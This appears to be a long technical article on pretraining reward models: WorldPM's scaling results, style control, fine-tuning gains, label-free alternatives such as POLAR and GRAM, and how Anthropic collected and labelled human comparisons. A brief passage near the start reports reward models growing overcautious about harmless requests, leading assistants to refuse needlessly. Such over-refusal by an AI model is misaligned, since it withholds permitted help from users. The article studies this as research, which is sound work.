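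Results on safety tests, which Wang and colleagues report in an appendix, fit none of the three patterns. On RMB's harmlessness test, more data lowered the loss of the smallest model, eventually made little difference to the middle one and raised the loss of the largest. The researchers connect this to requests that sound dangerous but are harmless, such as a question about weapons in a video game. Late in training, the models could still recognise truly harmful requests but became more cautious about harmless ones, which would lead a chat assistant to refuse more requests unnecessarily.

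### The sudden drop in training loss

The 72-billion-parameter model's training loss fell smoothly for most of the run, but dropped abruptly at about 12.6 million pairs, where the gradients also briefly became much larger. Wang and colleagues call this a "moment of epiphany" and suggest that the model had learned a more general way to represent preferences.

The model saw each pair only once, so the drop in training loss could not have come from recalling pairs it had already trained on. But a single run can't show what caused the drop. It came about four fifths of the way through, around update 1,230 of 1,536, and a quirk of the data at that point or of the optimiser could also have caused it. Repeating the training with the pairs in a different order would show whether the drop depends on the amount of data or on particular batches. A matching improvement on the held-out tests would be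 better evidence of a new representation than the training loss is.

The drop can't account for most of WorldPM's benefit. Wang and colleagues fine-tuned copies of the 72-billion-parameter model saved after training on 5, 10 and 15 million pairs, and the 5-million-pair copy already showed substantial gains.

### Does style explain the flat subjective results?

Wang and colleagues suspected that their models scored lower on the subjective tests because they disagreed with the judges about style. Early in training, a model relied heavily on length, picking the longer answer in 82% of the pairs where voters preferred it and in 43% of those where they didn't, but this preference weakened as training continued. If a test's judges like long answers, a model that stops favouring length may score worse even as it gets better at judging content.

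To separate the two effects, the researchers describe the difference in style between two responses with four numbers, one for length and the others for the counts of lists, headings and bold passages. Each number is the difference divided by the sum, which they then put on a common scale. A response of 300 tokens compared with one of 100 gets (300 − 100)/(300 + 100) = 0.5 before scaling. They then predict the judges' choices from a combined gap:

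R = α × D + β · Z

D is the gap between the reward model's two scores, and Z contains the four style differences. The weights α and β come from fitting R to the test's own labels. The version without style control sets β to zero but still fits α.

This gives each reward model the best available adjustment for the tastes of a particular group of judges, so any remaining difference between reward models should mostly reflect content. Style control can never raise the fitted loss, because β = 0 is always an option, so only the size of the reduction is informative.

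The adjustment made almost no difference for HelpSteer2, whose annotators worked under strict guidelines. It made a large difference for Chatbot Arena votes and GPT-4's labels, and that difference grew with both the amount of forum data and the size of the model. This is what we would expect if the models were becoming less biased toward long answers while these judges still favored them.

Best-of-N sampling gave similar evidence. Wang and colleagues had Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct write 256 responses to each prompt and used WorldPM models from different points in training to select one. The selected responses became shorter as training went on, and the 72-billion-parameter model chose shorter ones than the 7-billion-parameter model. The best amount of training differed between two benchmarks with AI judges. On AlpacaEval, where the judge is told only to pick the best output from a human perspective,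 the largest model peaked after 600,000 training pairs. On Arena-Hard, where the instructions call for concise answers, it kept improving until about 10 million.

Style explains only part of the flat results. After the adjustment, the 72-billion-parameter model did better than the 7-billion-parameter one, except on GPT-4's labels, where it remained slightly behind. So style had obscured a benefit from model size. But the loss still didn't fall with more forum data. Style is an especially weak explanation for HelpSteer2, where the results were flat even though style hardly affected them. Overconfidence isn't a sufficient explanation either, since fitting α corrects for gaps that are too wide overall.

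Wang and colleagues leave the question open and suspect that forum users' preferences conflict with the judges' in other ways too. They adjust only for length and formatting, which would not account for differences over tone, for example.

Wrong labels are another possible cause. In one Chatbot Arena comparison, a user asked whether a + c must divide b + d whenever a divides b and c divides d. One response gives a false proof that it must. The other gives a correct counterexample: 2 divides 4 and 3 divides 9, but 5 does not divide 13. The user voted for the false proof. WorldPM scored the false proof −1.84 and the counterexample 0.76, a gap of 2.6. Because the label favours the false proof, the loss on this pair is 2.67. The loss on such pairs grows as a model scores the correct answer further above the wrong one. The paper shows only a few examples, so they don't establish how common such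 labels are.

### Fine-tuning from WorldPM

The flat subjective results came from models trained only on forum votes. To test whether WorldPM is a good starting point for a reward model, Wang and colleagues fine-tuned its 7- and 72-billion-parameter versions on three datasets and compared them with the same Qwen models fine-tuned directly. The datasets were HelpSteer2 (about 7,000 pairs), UltraFeedback (about 100,000) and a collection from the RLHFlow project (about 800,000). The paper describes all three as human preference datasets, but language models supplied the ratings in UltraFeedback.

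The tables below give accuracy in per cent, first without WorldPM and then with it, after the correction for style. For the 7-billion-parameter model:

| Test | 7,000 pairs | 100,000 pairs | 800,000 pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot Arena votes | 63.3 → 64.9 | 63.2 → 63.9 | 66.2 → 66.8 |
| Knowledge (MMLU-Pro) | 63.6 → 66.5 | 65.6 → 66.7 | 68.0 → 70.3 |
| Instruction following (IFEval) | 58.8 → 57.3 | 57.4 → 57.0 | 62.1 → 62.4 |
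| Code (RM-Bench) | 57.7 → 61.0 | 59.2 → 62.9 | 65.4 → 67.8 |
| Mathematics (RM-Bench) | 70.7 → 76.0 | 72.1 → 75.7 | 76.6 → 80.4 |
| Misleading responses (OffsetBias) | 78.9 → 86.6 | 81.7 → 82.9 | 83.4 → 85.7 |
| Safety (RewardBench) | 90.7 → 94.5 | 91.8 → 89.5 | 90.9 → 92.0 |

For the 72-billion-parameter model:

| Test | 7,000 pairs | 100,000 pairs | 800,000 pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot Arena votes | 64.8 → 66.7 | 65.1 → 66.9 | 68.1 → 68.9 |
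| Knowledge (MMLU-Pro) | 70.2 → 75.0 | 72.4 → 75.1 | 79.0 → 79.3 |
| Instruction following (IFEval) | 59.2 → 63.6 | 60.6 → 64.3 | 64.3 → 65.4 |
| Code (RM-Bench) | 60.8 → 69.3 | 67.3 → 70.2 | 72.2 → 73.5 |
| Mathematics (RM-Bench) | 72.8 → 77.7 | 73.7 → 77.8 | 87.8 → 86.2 |
| Misleading responses (OffsetBias) | 83.1 → 89.8 | 87.3 → 88.1 | 87.9 → 87.5 |
| Safety (RewardBench) | 92.0 → 93.5 | 93.5 → 93.5 | 92.1 → 92.0 |

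The paper reports these comparisons as relative percentages, which makes most of them look larger than they would in percentage points. It gives the 72-billion-parameter model's improvement on code with 7,000 pairs as 14.08%, which is 8.6 percentage points. The abstract's claim that gains exceed 5% on many important tests is also relative.

Wang and colleagues conclude that WorldPM helps with datasets of every size. Averaging the changes over all 18 accuracy tests gives a more mixed result. The changes here are in percentage points:

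| Tests | 7B, 7,000 pairs | 7B, 100,000 | 7B, 800,000 | 72B, 7,000 pairs | 72B, 100,000 | 72B, 800,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Subjective (3) | +1.4 | +0.3 | +0.3 | +1.2 | +0.8 | +0.6 |
| Objective (8) | +2.6 | +2.1 | +1.6 | +5.2 | +3.3 | +0.8 |
| Adversarial (3) | +4.8 | +1.4 | +1.3 | +3.4 | −0.5 | −0.4 |
| Safety (4) | +2.1 | −0.2 | +1.5 | +0.9 | −0.4 | −0.4 |
| All 18 | +2.6 | +1.2 | +1.3 | +3.3 | +1.4 | +0.3 |

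With 7,000 pairs, the larger model gained more, as Askell and colleagues had found with small datasets. With 800,000 pairs, it gained an average of 0.3 points and got worse on 7 of the 18 tests, while the smaller model gained 1.3 points. The benefit therefore grows with model size only when fine-tuning data is scarce. The three datasets differ in quality and in who labelled them, so quantity isn't the only cause of the decline from left to right.

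Much of WorldPM's advantage on the adversarial tests came from being less influenced by style. Without the style correction, the 7-billion-parameter model fine-tuned on 7,000 pairs improved on OffsetBias by 18.6 points, from 63.8% to 82.4%. With the correction, it improved by 7.7 points. Developers who use the reward model's scores directly get uncorrected scores, so the larger gain may be more relevant in practice.

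The paper reports a single result for each combination of model and dataset, so it isn't clear which of the smaller differences would reappear in a second run. It also has no comparison model trained on the same StackExchange text with the votes removed or shuffled, which would test whether the text alone was responsible for the gains. Askell and colleagues' experiment makes that explanation less likely, since further language modelling on the better texts had little effect on their models.

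More forum data generally led to better fine-tuned models, though with diminishing returns. In the test with copies saved after 5, 10 and 15 million pairs, the average over objective tests improved most consistently. The subjective measures fluctuated a lot, but models with more forum training still tended to do better on them. Forum votes can therefore help with subjective preferences after fine-tuning, even though adding more of them did not improve subjective test results before fine-tuning.

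### Effects on the policy

Accuracy on preference pairs matters mainly because it should lead to better responses. Wang and colleagues first tested this by having the fine-tuned reward models choose among 64 responses. On Arena-Hard, starting from WorldPM raised the score of the 7-billion-parameter model's selections by 4.4, 4.2 and 2.2 points with the smallest, middle and largest fine-tuning datasets. The gains were 1.2, 1.2 and 0.4 points for the 72-billion-parameter model, which chose among responses from a stronger policy whose scores were already near 90. AlpacaEval scores mostly rose too, but with the 7-billion-parameter model and 800,000 pairs, the score fell by 2.3 points before the correction for length.

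The WorldPM team then used two 72-billion-parameter reward models, one started from WorldPM and one not, to train its own reasoning model, QwQ-32B. Both reward models learned from the team's private preference data. The team trained QwQ-32B with group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), a reinforcement learning algorithm that samples several responses to each prompt and rewards each one according to how far its score is above or below the group's average.

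| Benchmark | Without WorldPM | With WorldPM | Change in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Code (in-house) | 56.6 | 64.5 | +7.9 |
| Instruction following (in-house) | 61.2 | 66.2 | +5.0 |
| Creative writing (in-house) | 73.5 | 78.1 | +4.6 |
| Mathematics (in-house) | 60.1 | 62.4 | +2.3 |
| Open questions (in-house) | 70.3 | 71.4 | +1.1 |
| Arena-Hard | 91.1 | 93.1 | +2.1 |
| AlpacaEval | 90.9 | 91.0 | +0.1 |

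The abstract's "4% to 8%" for in-house tests is in percentage points, unlike its figure for fine-tuning, and leaves out the two smallest gains. On MT-Bench's ten-point scale, the score rose from 8.56 to 8.62. The in-house tests follow Arena-Hard's method, in which an AI judge compares responses, and nobody outside the company can rerun them. Still, the in-house gains are large for a change to the reward model alone, and one is in creative writing, where no program can check the answer.

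### Later evidence

Another group tested WorldPM as a source of rewards a few months later. In *Pre-Trained Policy Discriminators are General Reward Models*, Dou, Liu and colleagues (2025) trained four policies with PPO, using several reward models, including a version of the 72-billion-parameter WorldPM fine-tuned on UltraFeedback. They averaged the policies' scores over 20 benchmarks.

| Policy | Before RLHF | Skywork-Reward-27B | WorldPM-72B |
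|---|---|---|---|
| InternLM3-8B | 56.5 | 58.3 | 60.5 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 47.4 | 49.4 | 49.6 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 55.0 | 57.8 | 58.8 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 64.5 | 66.6 | 67.2 |

WorldPM scored highest of the five existing reward models for every policy, and Skywork-Reward-27B came second each time. But WorldPM was also by far the largest, so its lead of 0.2 to 2.2 points could come from size rather than forum pretraining. The comparison also isn't fully independent, because three researchers from Fudan worked on both projects.

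Accuracy on preference pairs may not capture all the benefits of pretraining. Dou and colleagues' reward model, POLAR, has a different pretraining stage that needs no human preference labels. When they left that stage out, the model remained competitive at predicting preferences, but the policy trained with it scored 2.4 points lower for the 7-billion-parameter version and 3.2 points lower for the 1.8-billion-parameter one. If forum pretraining works similarly, its small gains in accuracy on Chatbot Arena votes would understate its value for RLHF. WorldPM's results with QwQ-32B are consistent with this, but they came from different preference data.

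Adding more preference data does not always improve a reward model. Liu, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *Skywork-Reward-V2*, gathered preference pairs from more than 40 public sources. In an experiment with an early version of the collection, a model trained with 12 million additional uncurated pairs did no better than one trained only on their small starting set. When people and language models had checked the pairs, performance kept rising as the dataset grew. About 290,000 curated pairs were enough for an 8-billion-parameter model to beat the best earlier open model, which had 70 billion parameters.

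Liu and colleagues note that this partly agrees with WorldPM's flat subjective results. Their study isn't a replication, though, because language models, not forum votes, supplied the labels for many of their pairs, and they measured an average over several kinds of test. They also found that raising the batch size from 256 to WorldPM's roughly 10,000 pairs didn't change final performance, although training took about 35% less compute. This suggests that the improvement Wang and colleagues saw with larger batches came mostly from the extra data in those runs.

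Their finished models show that subjective preferences can improve with scale when the data is different. On the same Chatbot Arena votes, accuracy rose steadily with the size of the underlying Qwen3 model:

| Parameters | 0.6 billion | 1.7 billion | 4 billion | 8 billion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 65.3% | 67.6% | 69.5% | 70.6% |

This doesn't contradict WorldPM directly, because Wang and colleagues also saw an improvement between 1.5 and 7 billion parameters and a plateau only above that. But Liu and colleagues' model based on Llama 3.1 8B reached 77.3%, while the 72-billion-parameter WorldPM model fine-tuned on 800,000 pairs reached 68.3% without style correction. Since a much smaller model predicted the votes far better, noise in them can't be what stopped WorldPM from improving.

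That comparison uses a fixed benchmark, and the Llama-based model's lead may not hold on every test. *Evaluating Reward Model Generalization via Pairwise Maximum Discrepancy Competitions* (2026) ranks reward models on contentious cases chosen to expose their differences. The Llama-based model did much worse on those cases than on RewardBench 2, another fixed benchmark.

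## Can this pretraining work without human preference labels?

Preference-model pretraining can work without human preference labels, although most methods still need labelled data at a later stage. Most replace forum votes with comparisons that a program can construct, such as a real passage against a substitute. The model then learns whatever distinguishes the two sides, which may not be what people care about.

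### Real text against a substitute

Askell and colleagues tried an early version in 2021. They fine-tuned a language model of about 3 billion parameters to imitate the better texts in their Reddit pairs. They then kept the better text in each pair and replaced the worse one with a sample from that model.

After fine-tuning, reward models pretrained on these human-model pairs did much better on HellaSwag than those pretrained on the original pairs, and somewhat better on summarisation. Results on the Ethics tests were mixed. Askell and colleagues suspect the human-model pairs helped where the test contains model-written text. Language models wrote all of HellaSwag's wrong answers and many of the summaries, but none of the Ethics examples. A model that had merely learned to spot machine-written text would therefore have an advantage on the first two tests.

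Votes still determined which human text to keep, but the method doesn't need them, because a developer could pair any well-written passage with a model's attempt at the same subject. The bigger problem is that a language model writes every response in RLHF, so distinguishing human text from model text no longer helps identify the better response.

Fan, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Reward Modeling without Human Supervision*, removed both the votes and the text generator. They used ordinary web pages about mathematics:

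1. Join the pages into one long stream of text and cut it into pieces of equal length.
2. Split each piece into a beginning, which serves as the prompt, and a continuation.
3. Take a batch of 32 pieces and score every continuation as a response to every beginning.
4. Apply the pairwise loss, treating each beginning's own continuation as chosen and the other 31 as rejected.

One batch yields 32 × 31 = 992 comparisons. The researchers also penalise the square of every score, which keeps the scores close to zero. Without this penalty, best-of-N selection on school maths problems got worse as N grew and eventually did worse than choosing at random.

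Training on 11 million tokens raised a 3-billion-parameter Llama model's accuracy on RewardBench 2 by 7.7 points. It gained 16.1 points on maths and 5.4 on safety, a subject the training text wasn't chosen to cover. These are the highest gains at any point in training, so they slightly overstate the improvement. The model's final score was only 36.2%, on a benchmark where guessing gives about 25%.

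The rejected continuations had to be hard to rule out. When Fan and colleagues cut the text only at sentence boundaries, the overall gain shrank to 0.8 points. They explain that this version discards many pieces, so each batch mixes unrelated passages and the rejected continuations are obviously off topic. When the text can be cut anywhere, many pieces in a batch come from the same page.

The reinforcement learning results are less convincing. With a 7-billion-parameter reward model trained this way, a small Llama policy improved from 26.8% to 42.0% on a set of competition maths problems. But the policy reached 39.9% with the same reward model before any training, when its scalar head was still random. Most of the improvement therefore didn't depend on what the reward model had learned from web text.

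The method looks more useful as a pretraining stage. Fan and colleagues fine-tuned three versions of the 3-billion-parameter model on the same mixture of labelled preference data. The plain base model gained 6.5 points on RewardBench 2, the base model with web-text training gained 10.4, and the version Meta had already trained to follow instructions gained 13.1. They didn't add the web-text stage to the instruction-trained model, which is the combination most developers would want to know about.

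A reward model trained without labels can also score individual steps of reasoning. In *Unsupervised Process Reward Models*, Gadetsky, Kodryan and colleagues (2026) trained a step-scoring model without step labels or known final answers. On ProcessBench, it was up to 15 points more accurate than a prompted language model at finding the first mistake.

### Recognising the same writer

POLAR, Dou and colleagues' reward model, learns to tell whether two texts come from the same language model. They call each of these language models a policy, and they build a training example in four steps:

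1. Take the opening of a document, up to 1,024 tokens long.
2. Pick two policies at random from a pool of 184.
3. Have one policy write two continuations, a₁ and a₂, and have the other write one, b.
4. Give the reward model a₁ as a reference and train it to score a₂ above b.

The loss is the usual pairwise loss with the reference added as an input:

loss = log(1 + exp[r(x, a₁, b) − r(x, a₁, a₂)])

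Here x is the opening, and r(x, a₁, b) is the score of b when a₁ is the reference.

The reasoning behind this task starts from the ideal policy under a KL penalty, which multiplies the starting model's probability for each response by exp(r/β). Solving for the reward gives:

r(x, y) = β · log[π*(y|x) / π₀(y|x)] + a constant for each prompt

In this formula, π* is the ideal policy and π₀ is the starting model. Every reward function therefore corresponds to some target policy, and a response earns a high reward if the target policy is much more likely to produce it than the starting model is. A reward model that could recognise any policy's output could, in principle, guide training toward any of them.

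This is also why POLAR needs a reference answer every time it scores a response. Pretraining teaches it only which texts belong together, not which policies are good, so it has to score a response by its closeness to an example of the target.

The model first learns from human preferences during fine-tuning. Company staff ranked three responses to each of about 150,000 prompts. The top response is the reference, and the model learns to score the second above the third.

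The pretraining takes a lot of computation. The pool of policies includes 53 base models, 53 chat models and 78 checkpoints from the training of one base model. Together they generated 3.6 trillion tokens. Training the 7-billion-parameter version took about 160,000 GPU-hours, not counting the computation needed to generate the text.

In the RLHF experiments with four policies, POLAR-7B led to average scores 2.1 to 6.7 points higher than the 72-billion-parameter WorldPM model did. But POLAR had a reference answer to every prompt, and WorldPM scored responses without one. Dou and colleagues separated the two advantages by training simpler reward models on the same human rankings. The table gives the resulting average scores for InternLM3-8B, which scored 56.5 before RLHF:

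| Reward model | 1.8 billion parameters | 7 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| no reference, no POLAR pretraining | 57.6 | 59.7 |
| reference only | 59.5 | 60.8 |
| reference and POLAR pretraining | 62.6 | 63.2 |

Pretraining accounts for more of the improvement than the reference does. Training a model to imitate the references doesn't help much, since InternLM3-8B scored only 56.4 after supervised fine-tuning on them.

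The gains in predicting preferences are harder to attribute to pretraining. On science and engineering questions, POLAR-7B chose the better response 81.0% of the time, compared with 54.8% for the best existing reward model. Since POLAR did nearly as well here without its pretraining, much of that lead probably comes from learning to use the reference. The existing models were given the reference in their prompt but had not been trained to compare responses with it.

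Dou and colleagues also say that POLAR needs far fewer labels. They compare its 150,000 examples with about 15 million for WorldPM and 40 million for an 8-billion-parameter Skywork model. The comparison is misleading, because WorldPM's labels were free forum votes and Dou and colleagues say elsewhere in their paper that the Skywork model was trained on 80,000 pairs.

The pretraining loss falls predictably with model size, by about 3% for each doubling of the parameter count across five models with 50 million to 1 billion parameters. But this loss measures how well the model identifies policies, and some of the clues it can use have little to do with quality. For example, a few policies in the pool tended to repeat themselves endlessly. The researchers shortened these loops but deliberately left signs of the repetition, which would help a model recognise the policy.

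### Learning from unlabelled responses

GRAM, a generative reward model, begins with a stage that involves no comparison at all. Wang, Gan and colleagues (2025), in *GRAM*, a different team from WorldPM's, give a language model a prompt and train it to write two responses, one after the other. The loss is the ordinary next-token loss on both responses:

loss = −log P(y_a, y_b | x)

Neither response counts as better. The researchers believe this teaches the model how responses relate to prompts and gives it some general knowledge of how responses compare.

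In the second stage, the model learns from labelled pairs to answer A or B, like Dong and colleagues' pairwise model. The training target is a soft label, 90% for the correct letter and 10% for the other, a technique called label smoothing. If d is the model's log-odds for the correct letter, this amounts to adding a penalty on overconfidence to the Bradley–Terry loss:

loss = log(1 + exp(−d)) + 0.1 × d

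Wang and colleagues used 400,000 pairs from a public collection called Unified-Feedback and ignored the labels in the first stage. They compared GRAM with simpler models trained on the same preference data, and their accuracies on RewardBench show what each change contributed:

| Training method | Llama 3.1 8B | Llama 3.2 3B |
|---|---|---|
| scalar head | 74.1% | 72.8% |
| choice of A or B | 80.0% | 78.8% |
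| choice of A or B, label smoothing | 80.7% | 79.0% |
| choice of A or B, label smoothing, response-writing stage (GRAM) | 85.1% | 83.6% |

GRAM leads the scalar model by 11 points, but only about 4.5 of them come from the label-free stage. More than half come from the way the model gives its judgement.

In another experiment, Wang and colleagues fine-tuned models on just 5,000 labelled pairs of summaries. Without the response-writing stage, accuracy was 56.5%. With it, accuracy was 67.4% when the unlabelled responses included no summaries, 71.6% when they included some, and 74.7% when they were all summaries.

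The pretraining stage therefore helped even with unrelated responses, and more with relevant ones. Familiarity with the kind of text the model later had to judge could also explain both results. Training the model to write one response at a time would test whether writing them in pairs matters.

Wang, Mu and colleagues (2026), in *GRAM-R2*, extended the method to reward models that explain their choices. The team, which overlaps with GRAM's, had few examples with written explanations, so it used one model to write explanations for another:

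1. Train a 14-billion-parameter model to justify a given preference, using 40,500 labelled pairs with explanations written by people.
2. Have this model write explanations for 1 million labelled pairs that lack them.
3. Train the reward model on the results, so that it learns to write an explanation and then choose.
4. Have the reward model label 500,000 unlabelled examples from StackExchange, and have the 14-billion-parameter model explain those labels.
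5. Retrain the reward model on all the data so far, and repeat the labelling with new examples until there have been three rounds.
6. Fine-tune the reward model on the human-written explanations.

Each round can reinforce the reward model's own mistakes. To limit this, the researchers run the model several times on each example, take the majority choice and discard choices made with low confidence. Voting removes random errors but not consistent ones. If the model is biased toward longer answers, it will choose them in most runs, often with high confidence.

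The 8-billion-parameter version scored 85.7% on RM-Bench. A standard generative model trained on the same labelled data scored 79.2%, and a scalar model 76.0%. (The paper's headline gains of 6.9 and 10.1 points are slightly larger because they use a vote over 16 runs.) Its accuracy was higher than the generative model's by 8.7 points on maths and 8.1 on code, but only 1.2 on chat. Written reasoning can expose an error in a calculation or a program but may be less useful for judging conversation.

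These gaps reflect both written reasoning and unlabelled data, so they don't show how much the self-labelled examples contributed. The method also needs more than a million labelled pairs before it uses any unlabelled ones. The comparison excludes POLAR because the benchmarks provide no reference answers.

### How the comparisons define the reward

*Unsupervised Multimodal Reward Modeling* (October 2026) gives the clearest evidence of how much the choice of comparisons matters. To train reward models that judge text about images, Li, Fan and colleagues froze Qwen3-VL, a model that reads both, and trained only a linear head on top. In the smallest version, with 2 billion parameters, the head has just 2,048 weights.

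The training data came from 70,000 image captions on the web. For each one, a program made a corrupted copy, and the head learned to score the original higher. Most corruptions changed a colour, number, size or position (a red fence might become a blue one), replaced the end of the caption or shuffled its clauses. In about 15% of pairs, the program substituted the caption of a different image.

The head takes as input the average hidden state of the response from a layer below the top, and the researchers chose that layer using a benchmark with human labels. In the 4-billion-parameter model, using this layer scored 5.8 points higher than using the last one. The largest model, with 32 billion parameters, reached 72.4% on VL-RewardBench, compared with 65.8% for GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024. But on another benchmark, prompting the same 32-billion-parameter Qwen3-VL for a verdict scored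 64.6%, compared with 59.9% for the head.

Li and colleagues also derive what this kind of training rewards. If the scores could take any form, the best score for a response y to an input x would be, apart from a constant and a scale factor:

score(x, y) = log[p(y|x) / q(y|x)]

Here p is the probability of the response among the chosen texts and q is its probability among the rejected ones. If chosen captions are four times as likely as rejected ones to contain an exclamation mark and otherwise look the same, an exclamation mark adds log 4, or about 1.4, to the score, even though it has nothing to do with accuracy. Anything equally common in both sets has no effect. The formula is only approximate for a linear head, but it explains several of the results.

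When all the rejected captions came from other images, the head was 99% accurate in training but did worse on the benchmark than Qwen3-VL did without a head. The head could succeed in training by checking only whether the caption matched the image's general subject, but wrong captions in the benchmark usually match it too.

Li and colleagues also tried training on pairs of human and model-written captions for the same images, much as Askell and colleagues had done with Reddit comments. The resulting head scored 36% on Multimodal RewardBench, where guessing would give 50%. When choosing among a model's captions, it consistently picked ones that described more objects missing from the image. Human and model captions differ in length and style as well as accuracy, and the head apparently learned length and style instead. Making each pair by changing one word of a caption avoids most of this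 problem.

In another test, the researchers ranked the corruptions by how easily CLIP, an older model that matches images with text, could detect them. They trained one head on the quarter that CLIP noticed most and another on the quarter it noticed least, with 15,000 pairs each. On the main categories of Multimodal RewardBench the heads effectively tied, at 59.7% and 60.3%. On VL-RewardBench they were clearly different:

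| Skill | One head | Other head | Difference in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judging hallucinations (descriptions of things not in the image) | 72.0% | 78.4% | 6.4 |
| Judging reasoning | 63.4% | 56.8% | 6.6 |

The two heads used the same frozen model, kind of captions and training method. Only the selection of corruptions differed, and it changed which mistakes each head could detect. The first benchmark alone would give a developer no reason to choose one head over the other.

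A reward model can learn almost any preference about a property that the comparisons don't control, such as length. About two thirds of the corrupted captions were exactly as long as the original, and the rest were about 5% shorter. On a part of Multimodal RewardBench that depends heavily on length, the 2-billion-parameter version scored 99.8% and the 8-billion-parameter version scored 18.7%. The two versions had opposite preferences about length, although they were trained with the same method.

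Li and colleagues then trained a head on mistakes made by the same model whose responses it would judge. To find mistakes in captions, they used an automatic checker that compared each caption with a list of the objects in the image. For other questions, they used known answers. Trained on 3,462 pairs, the head selected captions that mentioned nonexistent objects 5.1 percentage points less often than the model's default captions did. But it scored 61.5% on VL-RewardBench, while the head trained on corruptions scored 66.9%. The checker supplied both the caption training labels and the final measure, so the 5.1-point reduction shows fewer invented objects rather than better captions in general.

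### What each method takes to be better

| Method | Text that scores higher | Alternative | Labels still used |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human-model pairs | a person's comment | a model's comment in the same thread | Reddit votes, then ranked pairs |
| Web continuations | the passage that really came next | other passages in the batch | none required |
| POLAR | text by the same policy as the reference | text by another policy | 150,000 human rankings of three responses |
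| GRAM, first stage | neither | – | 400,000 labelled pairs in the second stage |
| GRAM-R², self-labelling | the response the current model prefers | the other response | over 1 million labelled pairs |
| Caption corruption | the original caption | an altered copy | a labelled benchmark, to choose the layer |

A web page's real continuation can be wrong. If the page contains a mistaken proof, the next passage probably builds on the mistake, even though most readers would prefer one that corrected it. The method rewards relevance and consistency. Passages with these traits are usually also good on carefully selected maths pages, but might not be on other parts of the web.

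With POLAR, a response's score depends on the reference. If the reference contains an error, a correct response may score lower for disagreeing with it. A response that is better than the reference may also score lower for being different, which is a particular concern in creative writing, where two excellent stories can have little in common. Fine-tuning on human rankings should reduce these problems, but the model still scores every response by comparing it with a single reference.

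Corrupted captions train the model to judge accuracy about visible details, but they contain no information about how long a caption a person wanted or whether the details were worth mentioning. The original caption may also be wrong, in which case changing a word could improve it.

Self-labelling can't add a preference that the model lacks. For example, if the labelled data contained no evidence that people dislike flattery, the model would have no basis for marking flattering answers as worse, and every later round of training would repeat the omission.

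## How is the model fine-tuned on pairs that people have ranked?

Fine-tuning on human-ranked pairs teaches the reward model the preferences its developer wants it to have. Training simply continues with the pairwise loss at a low learning rate, often for a single pass through the data. Collecting the pairs is harder, because the developer has to decide who ranks the responses, what instructions they get and which model writes the text. Bai and colleagues at Anthropic documented these decisions in detail in 2022, and Meta and other developers have since trained on their comparisons.

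### How Anthropic collected its comparisons

Workers picked between two responses at every turn of a conversation, which typically produced about four comparisons. There were two versions of the task:

- For helpfulness, workers asked for help with any text-based task, such as editing a document or discussing a plan, and picked the more helpful and honest response.
- For harmlessness, workers did red-teaming, which means trying to provoke bad behaviour. They might ask for help with a bank robbery or try to draw out toxic language, and they picked the more harmful response. For training, that response counts as the worse one.

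The researchers mostly let workers decide what "helpful" and "harmful" meant, but they gave firmer guidance about honesty. One example in the instructions was a question about introducing a new dog to a cat. Workers were to distrust a response that linked to a pet-care website, because the model had no internet access and often made up addresses, and to reject one that passed on advice from "my son Cody", because the model has no son. A good response recommended a slow, controlled introduction and professional help if serious problems arose. When two responses were equally good or bad, workers pressed a button near the middle of the scale, and the researchers dropped the weakest preferences.

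About 80% of the data came from Amazon's Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks, and the rest from Upwork, a freelancing site. When the researchers first reviewed quality, about 20 workers had produced most of the data. The researchers judged these workers by how well they wrote and how varied their conversations were, because they expected people who did well on both to judge responses well too. They ended up with a regular group of about 30 workers. Of the 28 who answered a survey, 23 were aged 25 to 44 and 19 were white. Much of the data therefore reflects the judgement of a small and fairly uniform group.

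The comparisons came in three batches, each with better responses than the last:

| Batch | Source of the responses | Helpfulness comparisons | Red-teaming comparisons | Final reward model's accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base | a 52-billion-parameter model trained to act as if it had a prompt asking for good behaviour | 44,000 | 42,000 | 74% |
| Rejection sampling | best-of-N selection from that model, usually with N = 16 | 52,000 | 2,000 | 70% |
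| Online | a series of RLHF policies, updated about once a week | 22,000 | 0 | 67% |

The last column gives accuracy on held-out pairs from each batch. All three figures come from the same reward model, so accuracy fell because the pairs became harder. Bai and colleagues point out that telling two good responses apart may take more ability, that the data contain fewer good responses to learn from, and that good responses tend to have similar scores.

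During the online phase, Upwork workers could also rewrite a response. If the rewrite was an improvement, the dataset recorded it as better than the original. These pairs made up less than 10% of the online batch, but they could include responses better than anything the model had written.

### What label noise does to accuracy

Anthropic's researchers agreed with the workers on only about 63% of roughly 320 test comparisons. Some of this disagreement is noise, which limits how accurate a reward model can appear. Suppose again that every pair has a correct answer and that each person independently gets it wrong, here with probability e. Two people agree when both are right or both are wrong:

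agreement = (1 − e)² + e²

For 63% agreement, e is about 0.245. A perfect reward model would then match only 75.5% of held-out labels. If a reward model picks the better response with probability a, its measured accuracy is:

measured accuracy = a × (1 − e) + (1 − a) × e

A model that is right 90% of the time would have a measured accuracy of about 70%. Each extra point of measured accuracy corresponds to about two points of real accuracy, so a small gain on a benchmark can reflect a larger real improvement. Small gains are also hard to distinguish from chance, because the standard error is roughly half a point on 7,000 test pairs, about the number Anthropic held out from its first two batches.

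Results from other teams fit a ceiling of about 75%. *InternLM2 Technical Report* (Cai, Cao and colleagues, 2024) lists scores on the base helpfulness comparisons for three reward models: 74.0% for one from the Qwen team, 75.0% for UltraRM, an open model, and 75.1% for the team's own. Anthropic's model scored 74% on the base batch. These models differ in size and training data, so label noise is a natural explanation for their similar scores. However, the close match with 75.5% is partly luck. Bai and colleagues suspected that their 320 comparisons were a poor sample, because the reward model was several points less accurate on them than on the full test set.

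Random errors in people's rankings do less damage to the reward model than to its test score. They partly cancel out across similar pairs, so the model can still learn the right order if it has enough data. Consistent errors don't cancel out, so the model learns them as preferences.

Anthropic's data contains evidence of consistent disagreement between the workers and the researchers. On the 320 comparisons, the reward model predicted the workers' choices better than the researchers did. That would be impossible if the researchers were always right and the workers made only random mistakes, so the workers must have shared some preferences that the researchers didn't. For example, they often preferred responses containing web addresses that didn't work, despite the instructions. A reward model trained on such choices can learn to score responses higher for containing an address, and its test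 accuracy will go up because the held-out labels contain the same mistake.

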